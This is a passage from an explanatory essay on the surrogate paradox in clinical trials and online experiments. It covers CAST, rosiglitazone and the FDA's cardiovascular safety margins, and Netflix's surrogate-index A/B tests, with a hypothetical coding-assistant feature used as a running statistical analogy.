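Other early measurements would not have helped much either. The two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, angina, non-fatal heart attacks and several other complications. Athey and colleagues recommend adding surrogates to capture more of the paths from treatment to outcome, but in CAST many medically sensible ones would have shown no difference between the groups. Eleven patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, against three on placebo, so perhaps the drugs made some attacks fatal that patients would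 otherwise have survived. The investigators, however, concluded that they did not know the mechanism.

*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the study continued as CAST-II with a third drug, moricizine. The investigators changed the entry rules to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. Continuing was reasonable, since a surrogate that fails for two drugs may still work for another.

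Estimates of how many people the drugs killed outside the trial vary widely. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) repeats a figure of over 50,000 deaths from flecainide (brand name Tambocor). *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) refers only to thousands of lives. Any total depends on how many people took the drugs and how ill they were, which CAST did not measure.

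### Two definitions

Chen, Geng and Jia named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, published in 2007. Their definition concerns causes. As before, let W be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the long-term outcome, with higher values of S and Y being better. Write Y(w, s) for the outcome a person would have if somebody could set the treatment to w and the surrogate to s. The paradox occurs when all three of these statements are true:

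E[S(1) − S(0)] > 0

E[Y(w, s′) − Y(w, s)] > 0 whenever s′ is greater than s

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] < 0

On average, the treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

*Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) uses a looser definition. It keeps the first and third statements but replaces the second with a positive association, meaning that people with higher S tend to have higher Y, for whatever reason.

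The two definitions differ when the surrogate is correlated with good outcomes but does not cause them. Suppose people who carry umbrellas live longer because they are cautious, and a programme that hands out umbrellas causes a few accidents. The programme increases umbrella-carrying, which is correlated with longer life, but it shortens lives. This meets VanderWeele's definition but not the causal one, because carrying an umbrella does not itself lengthen life.

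VanderWeele's version is usually more useful for choosing a surrogate, because researchers can find associations in past records, while the causal version requires knowing what would happen if only the surrogate changed. CAST clearly meets his definition, but it is unknown whether it meets the causal one, because doctors could not suppress the extra beats without also exposing patients to the drugs' other effects.

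Many surrogates fail less badly than this. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that US regulators approved because it reduced plaque in the brain. According to the paper, later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Plaque reduction was a useless surrogate, but this was not a case of the paradox, which requires the treatment to do harm.

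VanderWeele traces the paradox to three possible causes: a harmful direct effect, confounding, and a treatment that changes the surrogate in different people from those whose outcomes depend on it. Any one of these alone can reverse the sign of an effect.

### A harmful direct effect

Suppose the treatment raises the surrogate by *a*, each unit of the surrogate raises the outcome by *b*, and the treatment also has a direct effect *d*. If these numbers are the same for everyone, then

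effect on the outcome = *a* × *b* + *d*

The paradox occurs when *a* and *b* are positive and *d* is negative enough to outweigh their product. In CAST, the drugs led to about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The same total would result if suppressing the arrhythmia prevented 10 deaths per 1,000 and the drugs caused 58 in some other way, or if suppression had no effect on deaths and the drugs caused 48.

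Even a small direct effect can reverse a treatment's benefit. If a treatment saves 2 lives per 1,000 through the surrogate, a side effect that kills 3 per 1,000 makes it harmful overall. Treatments with small benefits are therefore especially vulnerable to this reversal, and most changes to a mature product probably have small benefits.

### Confounding between surrogate and outcome

Let U be a hidden trait, such as the general health of a patient's heart, and suppose that

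S = W + U and Y = −0.5S + 2U

Among untreated people W is 0, so S equals U and the outcome Y equals 1.5 times the surrogate S. The treatment raises S by 1 but leaves U unchanged, so Y falls by 0.5. A surrogate index fitted to the records of untreated people would predict that Y rises by 1.5, which is 2 too high.

The treatment changes Y only by changing S, so it has no direct effect. The surrogate itself is slightly harmful, but it looks beneficial because healthy hearts have both a steadier rhythm and a better chance of survival. This example has the same structure as Chen's example of a hidden trait, in which the index predicted twice the true effect. With the different coefficients used here, the prediction has the wrong sign.

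Random assignment doesn't remove this problem. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* that researchers measure the surrogate after treatment has begun. Randomizing the treatment therefore doesn't randomize who ends up with a high value of the surrogate.

### Effects on different people

The third cause is a failure of transitivity. It seems natural that if the treatment improves S, and S improves Y, the treatment must improve Y. This reasoning works for a single person, but it can fail for averages. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient:

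| | Effect of treatment on S | Effect of one unit of S on Y | Effect of treatment on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Second half | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |

The treatment harms every single patient, although both averages that a researcher might check are positive. Multiplying these averages gives +0.25, which is wrong because the average of a product also depends on how the two quantities vary together:

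average effect on Y = 0.5 × 0.5 + covariance = 0.25 − 2.25 = −2

The covariance is negative because the surrogate improves most in people for whom a higher value is bad. Similarly, removing the coding assistant's confirmation step might help beginners finish many more tasks, but each extra task would add mistakes they can't see. It might also distract experts, so that they finish fewer tasks that would have improved their projects. The average number of finished tasks could rise while both groups' projects got worse.

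MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, restate the three causes as questions about any proposed surrogate. Might the treatment harm the outcome by another path? Might confounding explain the association? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate matters? We can be more confident in the surrogate if the answer to all three is "probably not". They acknowledge that the answers are subjective and depend on background knowledge. This is a serious limitation, because many cardiologists before CAST could presumably have answered "probably not" to every question.

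### Conditions that rule out the paradox

Statisticians have looked for conditions that researchers could check in data instead. Chen, Geng and Jia showed that the paradox can occur even when a surrogate meets the surrogacy assumption from the last section, under which the treatment adds no information about the outcome once we know the surrogate. It can also occur when a surrogate meets either of two other criteria then in use.

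Suppose, for example, that every untreated patient has a surrogate score of 5, and the treatment moves half of them to 4 and the other half to 10. The mean score rises from 5 to 7. Now suppose the outcome depends only on the score and is 20 for a score of 4, 60 for 5 and 65 for 10. The mean outcome falls from 60 to 42.5. A surrogate index that has learned these three values will predict the fall, because it makes a prediction for each person before averaging. A researcher who compares only the mean scores will approve a harmful treatment.

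Ma and colleagues set out a stronger set of conditions, which Wu and others proposed in 2011. Let μ₁(s) be the mean outcome among treated people with surrogate value s, and μ₀(s) the same for untreated people. The treatment cannot lower the average outcome if:

- it shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, so that P(S > s | W = 1) ≥ P(S > s | W = 0) for every s;
- higher surrogate values go with outcomes that are at least as good in the untreated group, so that μ₀(s) never falls as s rises;
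- treated people do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value, so that μ₁(s) ≥ μ₀(s) for every s.

The proof splits the treatment's effect into two parts:

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = E[ μ₁(S(1)) − μ₀(S(1)) ] + ( E[μ₀(S(1))] − E[μ₀(S(0))] )

The first part compares treated and untreated people at the same surrogate values, and the third condition keeps it from being negative. The second part is the gain from moving people to better surrogate values. It can't be negative either, because the treatment shifts the surrogate's distribution upwards and μ₀ never falls as the surrogate rises.

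The example in which patients moved from 5 to 4 violates the condition on the distribution. The confounding example violates the condition on outcomes at equal surrogate values, because a treated person with S = 3 has U = 2 and an outcome of 2.5, while an untreated person with the same S has U = 3 and an outcome of 4.5. A toxic drug would usually violate this second condition too, because patients who take it do worse than untreated patients with the same surrogate values.

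The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A treatment that slightly violates one may still be beneficial, so a researcher can't judge from a failed check how worried to be. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), by Yin and colleagues, derives criteria that depend only on observed data and are also nearly necessary, but only when the surrogate and the outcome each take two values.

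A more serious problem is that researchers can check these conditions only in a study that recorded the long-term outcome. If they have the outcome for both groups, they can measure the treatment's effect on it directly and don't need a surrogate. They rely on the surrogate in the next study, where the outcome is missing and nobody can check how the surrogate relates to it. Hsiao and Parast call it arguably irrelevant whether the conditions held in the study that validated the surrogate.

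Suppose a drug raises the surrogate by 2, each unit of the surrogate raises the outcome by 1, and the drug has no direct effect on the outcome. It passes every check and raises the outcome by 2. A second drug also raises the surrogate by 2 but has a direct effect of −3, so it lowers the outcome by 1. The study of the first drug was sound but contained no information about the second drug's toxicity. The relation between surrogate and outcome can also change if the new study enrols different people or gives the treatment differently.

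### Estimating the risk in the next study

Hsiao, Tian and Parast try to measure how far the relation would have to change before a new treatment became harmful. They assume one completed study with both surrogates and outcomes, and one new study with surrogates only. Their method generates many altered versions of the curves μ₀ and μ₁ from the completed study, each within a chosen distance of the originals. It then applies each altered pair to the surrogate values in the new study and calculates the treatment's effect on the outcome.

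The resilience probability is the share of these simulated effects that are negative. The name is confusing because a high value means the paradox is likely. The resilience bound is a lower limit for the simulated effect. If the bound is below zero, the paradox is possible within the changes considered. The resilience set contains the altered curves for which this bound stays above a level the researcher chooses.

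As a simplified example, suppose the old curves predict a benefit of 2, and the analyst thinks the true effect could differ from this by a normally distributed amount. The probability of harm is about 2% if the standard deviation of that amount is 1, 16% if it is 2, and 31% if it is 4. The probability therefore depends on a standard deviation that the analyst has to choose, because one completed study cannot show which is right. The method is best for finding how large a change would alter a decision, but it can't show whether such a change has happened.

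With several completed trials, researchers can estimate this variation instead. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues build on work by Elliott and others that represents each trial by two numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. The method fits a joint normal distribution to these pairs and uses it to calculate the chance that a new trial will combine a good effect on the surrogate with a bad effect on the outcome. This probability quantifies the trial-level surrogacy that a validated surrogate requires.

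Suppose that across past trials, the effects on the surrogate and on the outcome both average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If we ignore sampling error, a new treatment that raises the surrogate by 0.5 has a 16% chance of harming the outcome. For that risk to fall to 2.5%, the treatment would have to raise the surrogate by about 1.2. But if the correlation is the same and past treatments improved the outcome by an average of only 0.2, a new one that raises the surrogate by 1 has a 37% chance of being harmful. So a strong correlation between effects doesn't rule out the paradox when the benefits are small. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues also let the risk differ between groups of patients, because a treatment that is safe for the people in past trials may not be safe for a new population.

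Hsiao and Parast's newer method keeps more information from each trial by using the whole curve that relates surrogate to outcome, rather than two numbers, with separate curves for treated and untreated patients. It treats each study's curve as a random variation on a common one, using a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves. It estimates how much the curves vary from the completed studies, then draws, say, 500 sets of possible outcomes for the new study and counts how often the treatment is harmful.

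This removes the need to choose the amount of variation by hand, but it assumes that the next study will differ from past ones only as much as they differed from each other. That may be reasonable for the tenth drug of a familiar type, but the calculated risk becomes less reliable the more a new treatment differs from earlier ones. If none of the completed trials included a drug with a hidden toxicity, for example, the estimated variation will not allow for one, and the calculated risk could be close to zero for a drug that kills people.

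### Good averages and harmed individuals

Every method so far asks whether the average effect on the outcome is negative. A treatment can improve the average and still seriously harm some people. Ma and colleagues define an individual surrogate paradox to cover this case. It uses harm rates, the shares of people who end up worse off. The paradox occurs if the treatment worsens the surrogate for at most a share c₁ of people, a higher surrogate worsens the outcome for at most a share c₂, and yet the treatment worsens the outcome for more than c₁ + c₂:

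P(S(1) < S(0)) ≤ c₁

P(Y(w, s′) < Y(w, s)) ≤ c₂ whenever s′ is greater than s

P(Y(1) < Y(0)) > c₁ + c₂

The clearest case is when c₁ and c₂ are both zero. The treatment then never worsens anyone's surrogate, and a better surrogate never hurts anyone, but some people still end up worse off. Ma and colleagues construct an example with a yes-or-no surrogate and outcome in which the treatment helps 26.5% of people and harms 23.5%, raising the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points. The surrogacy assumption holds exactly, because half the people with a poor surrogate value and three-quarters of those with a good value have a good outcome, whether or not they were treated.

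They also give the example of warfarin, a blood thinner that prevents strokes in people with a common heart-rhythm disorder. It also causes major bleeding in some of them, which can be fatal. If warfarin lowers everybody's risk of stroke and fewer strokes mean longer lives, average survival in a trial could improve even though the drug killed some of the patients.

Rare harms from AI products usually take this form. If a coding assistant saves most developers an hour a week and destroys the files of one in 10,000, the average outcome will probably improve. This would not be a surrogate paradox under either of the average-based definitions, and the change could satisfy all the conditions in the previous sections. To exclude the harm using Ma and colleagues' definition, c₁ + c₂ would have to be below 1 in 10,000, and verifying that would take an enormous study even if the harm appeared immediately.

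Ma and colleagues found only one existing criterion that rules out the individual paradox without further assumptions. It requires that the surrogate have two possible values and that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. The treatment can then worsen someone's outcome only by changing their surrogate. Either it worsens the surrogate, which happens to at most a fraction c₁ of people, or it improves the surrogate and the improvement harms them, which happens to at most a fraction c₂. This guarantee fails if the surrogate has three or more values. Few real products could meet the criterion, because it allows no direct effects.

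Counting the people a treatment has harmed is also difficult, even in a perfect trial that lasts long enough. Suppose 10% of untreated patients die and 7% of treated patients do. The treatment may have saved 3% and harmed nobody, if the 7% would have died anyway. Or it may have killed all 7%, who would otherwise have lived, and saved the 10% who would otherwise have died. Both cases produce the same death rates, and we can't tell which occurred because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the treatment. Harm from software is sometimes easier to attribute, because a log may record that the assistant issued the command that deleted a file.

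Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, take this uncertainty as their starting point. Write Δ_S and Δ_Y for the treatment's effects on one person's surrogate and outcome. With a single surrogate, they look for a multiplier β that makes β × Δ_S as close as possible to Δ_Y. The improvement over ignoring the surrogate altogether is

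R(β) = E[Δ_Y²] − E[(Δ_Y − βΔ_S)²] = 2β E[Δ_S Δ_Y] − β² E[Δ_S²]

We cannot determine E[Δ_S Δ_Y], which measures whether the people whose surrogate improves are the same people whose outcome improves, from the trial data. Earlier methods handled this by assuming a convenient relation between what would happen to a person with the treatment and without it. Liu and colleagues instead consider every relation that fits the trial data and seems plausible to them, and choose the β that does best in the worst case.

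If E[Δ_S Δ_Y] could be either positive or negative, any nonzero β would in some cases do worse than leaving the surrogate out, so the method leaves it out by setting β to zero. Information about patients before treatment can narrow the range of possible values and allow a less cautious choice of β. Because the method is cautious, it will also reject or discount some surrogates that would have worked, as Liu and colleagues found in their simulations.

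They applied the method to trials in chronic kidney disease, using the change in kidney function at 18 months as a surrogate for the change at two years. This is much easier than predicting deaths from heart rhythm, because the surrogate is an earlier measurement of the same outcome and the gap is only six months. The method allows a new population to have a different mix of patients, but it assumes that similar patients respond the same way in both populations. It would not protect against a new drug with a toxicity that the original lacked.

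A surrogate can also have a good worst-case score and still miss a rare harm. Suppose a treatment improves the outcome by 1 for nearly everyone but worsens it by 10 for one person in 10,000, and the surrogate predicts an improvement of 1 for everyone. The mean squared error of that prediction is 11² ÷ 10,000, or 0.0121, while E[Δ_Y²] is about 1.01. By this measure, the surrogate accounts for 98.8% of the treatment's effects, even if we know exactly how each person would have fared with and without the treatment.

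## Diabetes drugs: a surrogate for benefit that did not cover harm

In CAST, the surrogate failed to predict the outcome it was meant to predict. Blood sugar is a better surrogate in that respect, because lowering it does protect patients from some complications of diabetes. Rosiglitazone, a drug for type 2 diabetes, lowered blood sugar as intended. But people came to suspect that the drug also caused heart attacks, and measuring blood sugar could not show whether it did.

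### What HbA1c predicts

Doctors track blood sugar with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it. It reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, so a drug's effect on it appears within a short trial. The damage from diabetes takes years to develop. Some is microvascular, affecting the small blood vessels of the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and some is macrovascular, affecting the large vessels and causing heart attacks and strokes.

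The FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), summarises the evidence for controlling blood sugar. In type 1 diabetes, a large trial had shown that tight control reduced microvascular damage, and long-term follow-up of the same patients found macrovascular benefits too. In type 2, there was also compelling evidence that tight control reduced microvascular complications. The FDA therefore accepted a fall in HbA1c as proof that a diabetes drug worked.

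The evidence was much weaker for heart disease in type 2 diabetes. A background paper by the FDA (2018) describes ACCORD, a trial that randomly assigned patients to a target HbA1c of either 6% or less or the usual 7% to 7.9%. The group with the lower target had slightly fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined, but the difference could have been due to chance. In that group, 257 patients died from all causes, compared with 203 in the other group. In an earlier trial, patients who took the diabetes drug tolbutamide died of cardiovascular causes at about two and a half times the rate of patients on diet alone.

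*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) reports that more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes have cardiovascular causes. The FDA was therefore approving drugs based on a surrogate that had been shown to work for eye and kidney disease, although most of the patients would die of cardiovascular disease.

### 158 heart attacks in 42 trials

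The FDA approved rosiglitazone in 1999, and annual sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006 (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Updating Insights into Rosiglitazone and Cardiovascular Risk through Shared Data*). The trials behind the approval were too small to show how the drug affected the heart, so Nissen and Wolski combined 42 randomized trials in a meta-analysis.

| | Rosiglitazone | Other drugs or placebo |
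|---|---|---|
| Patients | 15,560 | 12,283 |
| Heart attacks | 86 | 72 |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 39 | 22 |

Nissen and Wolski compared the groups within each trial, then combined the results. They found an odds ratio for heart attack of 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) with rosiglitazone. For events this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of risks, so the best estimate was a 43% increase in risk. For cardiovascular death, the odds ratio was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74). Dividing total heart attacks by total patients instead gives 0.55% for rosiglitazone and 0.59% for the comparison group, but these totals probably make the drug look safer than it was. Patients in a short trial have less time to have a heart attack, and the smaller, shorter trials had many more patients on rosiglitazone than in their comparison groups (11,469 against 6,754), while one of the two large trials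 had twice as many patients in its comparison group as on rosiglitazone.

Nissen and Wolski acknowledged many of the weaknesses in their analysis. The trials were not designed to study heart disease, and in most of them no central committee had checked whether the reported heart attacks were real. The trials averaged fewer than four heart attacks each, so reclassifying a few cases could change the result. Nissen and Wolski also had no data on individual patients.

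Another objection concerned trials with no events. Nissen and Wolski left out six of these because an odds ratio could not be calculated for them. In a larger set of 54 rosiglitazone trials described in *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, 15 had no major cardiovascular events in any group and another 21 had events in only one group. With data this sparse, the result depends partly on how the analyst handles zero counts. A review, *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, notes that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant under some other, arguably better, corrections. In about two-thirds of the 54 trials, control patients were also more likely to drop out, so fewer of their heart attacks may have been recorded.

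Still, *Rosiglitazone* (Friedrich and colleagues, 2009) lists other meta-analyses that supported the finding on heart attacks, including those by the manufacturer (GlaxoSmithKline), the FDA and the Cochrane Collaboration. In July 2007 an advisory board to the FDA voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*.

### RECORD and its re-examination

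In 2000, European regulators had asked for a trial of rosiglitazone's effect on heart outcomes. The resulting trial, RECORD, compared rosiglitazone plus either metformin or a sulfonylurea with the combination of those two older drugs in 4,447 patients. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that, after an average of 5.5 years, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular death or hospitalisation was 0.99 (interval 0.85 to 1.16). A hazard ratio compares the rates of events in two groups over time, and 1 means no difference. For heart attacks, it was 1.14 (interval 0.80 to 1.63). That interval includes both a 20% reduction and Nissen and Wolski's 43% increase, so RECORD could not settle the dispute about heart attacks.

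The trial also had a design problem because patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone, and this could have influenced which events doctors reported. FDA advisers worried that the low number of events meant the trial had missed some. In September 2010 the agency restricted rosiglitazone to patients who were already doing well on it or could not control their blood sugar with other drugs (FDA, 2011). It also required GlaxoSmithKline to commission an independent re-examination of RECORD.

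A team at Duke University searched the trial's records for missed events and reassessed every death and every suspected heart attack or stroke. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports heart attacks in 68 patients on rosiglitazone and 60 on the older drugs, with a hazard ratio of 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59). The hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke combined was 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17). Both were very close to the original results.

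This made it unlikely that biased judging had produced RECORD's result, but the team could not recover events that nobody had recorded. Follow-up for the combined outcome was complete for only 83% of patients, and the reviewers had enough information to classify fewer than half of the deaths. Husten predicted in *Report on the RECORD Trial Released* (2013) that the trial's critics would not be satisfied.

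In November 2013, the FDA decided to remove the restrictions on prescribing, on the grounds that RECORD did not confirm the 2007 signal (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). The FDA (2015) then ended the last special safety requirements.

Wallach and colleagues later obtained GlaxoSmithKline's data on individual patients in 33 trials. For most of the trials that earlier meta-analyses had also used, these data contained more heart attacks than the company's published summaries. In the final version of their study (2020), the odds ratio was 1.17 (interval 0.92 to 1.51) for heart attack and 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. RECORD's interim report, *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2007), had already found more than twice the rate of heart failure on rosiglitazone. So the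 drug very probably causes heart failure, while its effect on heart attacks is uncertain and probably smaller than a 43% increase.

This is consistent with the evidence that lower HbA1c protects small blood vessels, because harm to the heart is a different outcome, which HbA1c was never shown to predict. Other early measurements might have given a partial warning. Rosiglitazone raised LDL cholesterol, a known risk factor for heart disease, by 18.6% in 26 weeks at the higher dose. But Nissen and Wolski thought the apparent harm was too large and too fast for cholesterol alone to explain.

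They also describe a trial of pioglitazone, a closely related drug that lowers blood sugar in the same general way. Patients who took it had 16% fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths than patients on placebo, but this was a secondary measure, and the difference on the main measure could have been due to chance. If the two drugs do affect heart risk differently, no single rule for predicting the change in that risk from a fall in HbA1c could be right for both.

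### Ruling out 1.8, then 1.3

In December 2008 the FDA kept HbA1c as the measure of benefit and added a separate test for harm. Companies had to compare cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes between patients on each new type 2 diabetes drug and a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could sell the drug but generally had to run a further trial to bring it below 1.3.

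These limits are non-inferiority margins, which means the data must rule out any harm larger than the limit. In an ordinary test for harm, the analyst assumes the drug is safe and looks for evidence that it isn't. A small trial rarely provides any, so a company that collects little data is likely to pass. With a margin, a small trial gives a wide confidence interval that extends past the limit, and the company fails. To pass, it has to collect enough data to show that any harm is below the limit.

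The number of events needed follows from a standard approximation. If the two groups are the same size and have E events between them, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2/√E. For a drug with no effect on the heart to have a 90% chance of passing a margin M, the trial needs about

E = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)²

This gives 122 events for a margin of 1.8 and 611 for a margin of 1.3. SUSTAIN-6, a pre-approval trial of the drug semaglutide with 3,297 patients, was designed to continue until at least 122 events had occurred. Companies had far fewer before the guidance. In the original programmes, the FDA counted 40 cardiovascular events for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. With 18 events and an estimated ratio of exactly 1, the interval would extend up to about 2.5, so the drug could have more than doubled the risk.

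A drug can pass and still cause harm. If 20 patients in 1,000 would normally have one of these events in a year, a ratio just under 1.3 would mean almost 6 more patients having one. The FDA also warned companies not to look only at the upper limit, since an estimate of 1.5 would be worrying even with an upper limit below 1.8.

A margin also protects only against the harms that are counted. In the Duke team's re-examination of RECORD, the upper limit for cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke combined was 1.17, so by that result rosiglitazone would have passed both tests. That measure did not include heart failure, the harm with the strongest evidence.

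The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose the coding assistant destroys the files of one user in 10,000 with or without the confirmation step. The firm would need about 1.2 million users in the test to rule out an 80% increase in that rate, and about 6.1 million to rule out a 30% increase.

### Benefits and harms nobody had predicted

By October 2018, eight drugs had completed trials under the guidance. None of the trials found an increase in the combined risk of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, and several found a reduction. Empagliflozin's benefit came mainly from fewer cardiovascular deaths. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA later approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death in people with type 2 diabetes.

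HbA1c had revealed neither these benefits nor rosiglitazone's harms. Doctors in the trials could adjust patients' other diabetes drugs in both groups, so differences in blood sugar may explain little of the effect. Most of the FDA's advisers accepted that the mechanisms were unknown and thought each drug needed its own assessment, according to the agency's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019).

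The trials also found harms outside the main combined outcome. In SAVOR-TIMI, which compared saxagliptin with placebo, more patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure. The FDA calls this increase nominally significant, because the trial examined many outcomes and one of them could cross the usual threshold by chance. A shorter trial of alogliptin, a drug of the same type, found an increase of similar size that was not significant. Trials of canagliflozin found more amputations, but the trial of the related drug empagliflozin did not.

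SAVOR-TIMI enrolled 16,492 patients, followed them for a median of 2.1 years and recorded 1,222 major cardiovascular events, about 30 times as many as the 40 in saxagliptin's original programme. Without a trial that large, the heart failure result would probably have gone unnoticed. But asking for such trials for every drug, including those with no warning signs, was expensive. When the FDA asked its advisers in 2018 whether to keep asking for them, they voted 10 to 9 in favour, and all of them wanted the rules changed.

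The FDA's draft guidance *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 guidance. In place of a fixed margin for all drugs, it recommends at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in the main pre-approval trials, with at least 1,500 patients taking it for a year or more and 500 for two years or more. At least 600 patients should already have cardiovascular disease. The agency made the change mainly because no outcome trial had found an increase in heart attacks or similar events. That record is reassuring, though the 2008 guidance may have discouraged companies from developing riskier drugs.

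SAVOR-TIMI alone provided roughly 17,000 patient-years on saxagliptin, more than four times the new minimum. If a harm appears only in the second year and affects one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 500 patients treated for two years will experience it.

### Approval while the trial continues

US law also allows provisional approval on weaker surrogates. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 for serious diseases, a company can sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was approved this way because it reduced plaque. The post-approval trials required under the 2008 guidance instead tested for harm in drugs whose benefit the FDA had already accepted.

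Confirmatory trials have often been late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete trials. Many of these approvals were recent, but 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original planned completion date.

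Even a completed trial may not lead to quick action. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also requires companies to report on progress about every six months and gives the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

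A software firm could release a feature on similar terms, with a holdout as its confirmatory trial. The firm would have to set up the holdout before the general release, because once everybody has used the coding assistant without confirmations, no unexposed group is left for comparison. It would also help to decide in advance what result would lead the firm to restore the confirmation step.

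## Tests at Netflix, Facebook and other platforms: how often short and long results agree

Online platforms can check their surrogates more easily than drug companies can. They run thousands of randomized tests, and if they let some of these continue for months, they can compare the early prediction with the later result. Netflix did this for 200 tests and found that two weeks of data usually led to the same decision as two months. But tests at Facebook and YouTube show that the effects of some changes reverse after the first few weeks.

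### Two weeks of data against nine

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues re-examined 200 past tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023). The tests had compared 1,098 new versions, called arms, with a control. The long-term outcome was a daily measure of each member's behaviour, averaged over the first 63 days.

The researchers then asked what Netflix would have concluded from the first 14 days alone. They predicted each member's 63-day average with a linear formula:

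predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Here Y₁ is the outcome on day 1, Y₂ the outcome on day 2, and so on. This is an autosurrogate, because it predicts the outcome from early values of the same outcome. The researchers learned the weights either from the same members' behaviour in the 63 days before the test or from another test in the same part of the product, and the two versions gave very similar results.

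On average, the predicted effects were neither too high nor too low, although large errors were more common than a normal distribution would produce. To see how the errors would have affected decisions, the researchers supposed that Netflix launches an arm whenever its effect is positive and statistically significant. Decisions based on 14 days of data agreed with decisions based on 63 days about 95% of the time. Of the arms the index would have launched, 79% also passed at 63 days (its precision). Of the arms that passed at 63 days, the index would have launched 65% (its recall). It would have launched no arms that were significantly harmful at 63 days.

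Zhang and colleagues argue that two-week tests are worthwhile even though they miss a third of the good versions. With a recall of 65%, Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to find as many improvements as it does with longer tests, but the shorter length could free enough capacity to run up to four times as many. Their argument assumes that good ideas don't become scarcer as the firm tests more of them, that their effects are additive, and that extra tests cost very little. It also leaves out harm that appears after day 63.

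### What 95% agreement means

Suppose 95 of every 100 new versions have no detectable effect. Someone who always answers "no effect", without looking at any data, will be right 95% of the time. A high rate of agreement between short and long results is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how often the long result was "no effect".

At Netflix, about 79% of arms showed no significant effect at 63 days, so predicting no effect for every arm would have matched the long test about 79% of the time. The surrogate index showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms. Because these shares differ by about 7.5 percentage points, the two sets of results can agree on at most about 92.5% of arms when each result is classed as positive, negative or no effect. The 95% agreement rate therefore probably describes the simpler choice between launching and not launching.

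On that reading, the published precision and recall imply that roughly one arm in ten passed at 63 days. For 1,000 arms, the results would look like this:

| | Passed at 63 days | Did not pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index would launch | 65 | 17 | 82 |
| Index would not launch | 35 | 883 | 918 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The two decisions agree for 948 arms, or about 95%. A firm that never launched anything would agree with the 63-day decision for 900 arms. The index is clearly better than never launching, since it finds 65 of the 100 improvements, but precision and recall describe its value much better than the agreement rate does.

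The same arithmetic suggests that the index missed many harmful effects, even though it rarely led to harmful launches. If 21% of arms had a significant effect at 63 days and 10% were improvements, about 11% made the outcome worse. The index showed significant effects in 13.5% of arms, and about 8% were launches, so it could have flagged at most 5% or so as harmful. It would therefore have shown no significant effect for at least half of the harmful arms. These figures are rough because the published ones are rounded. The errors did little damage under a rule of launching only clear improvements, but they would matter a great deal to a firm that releases a cheaper or faster version unless the test shows that it is worse.

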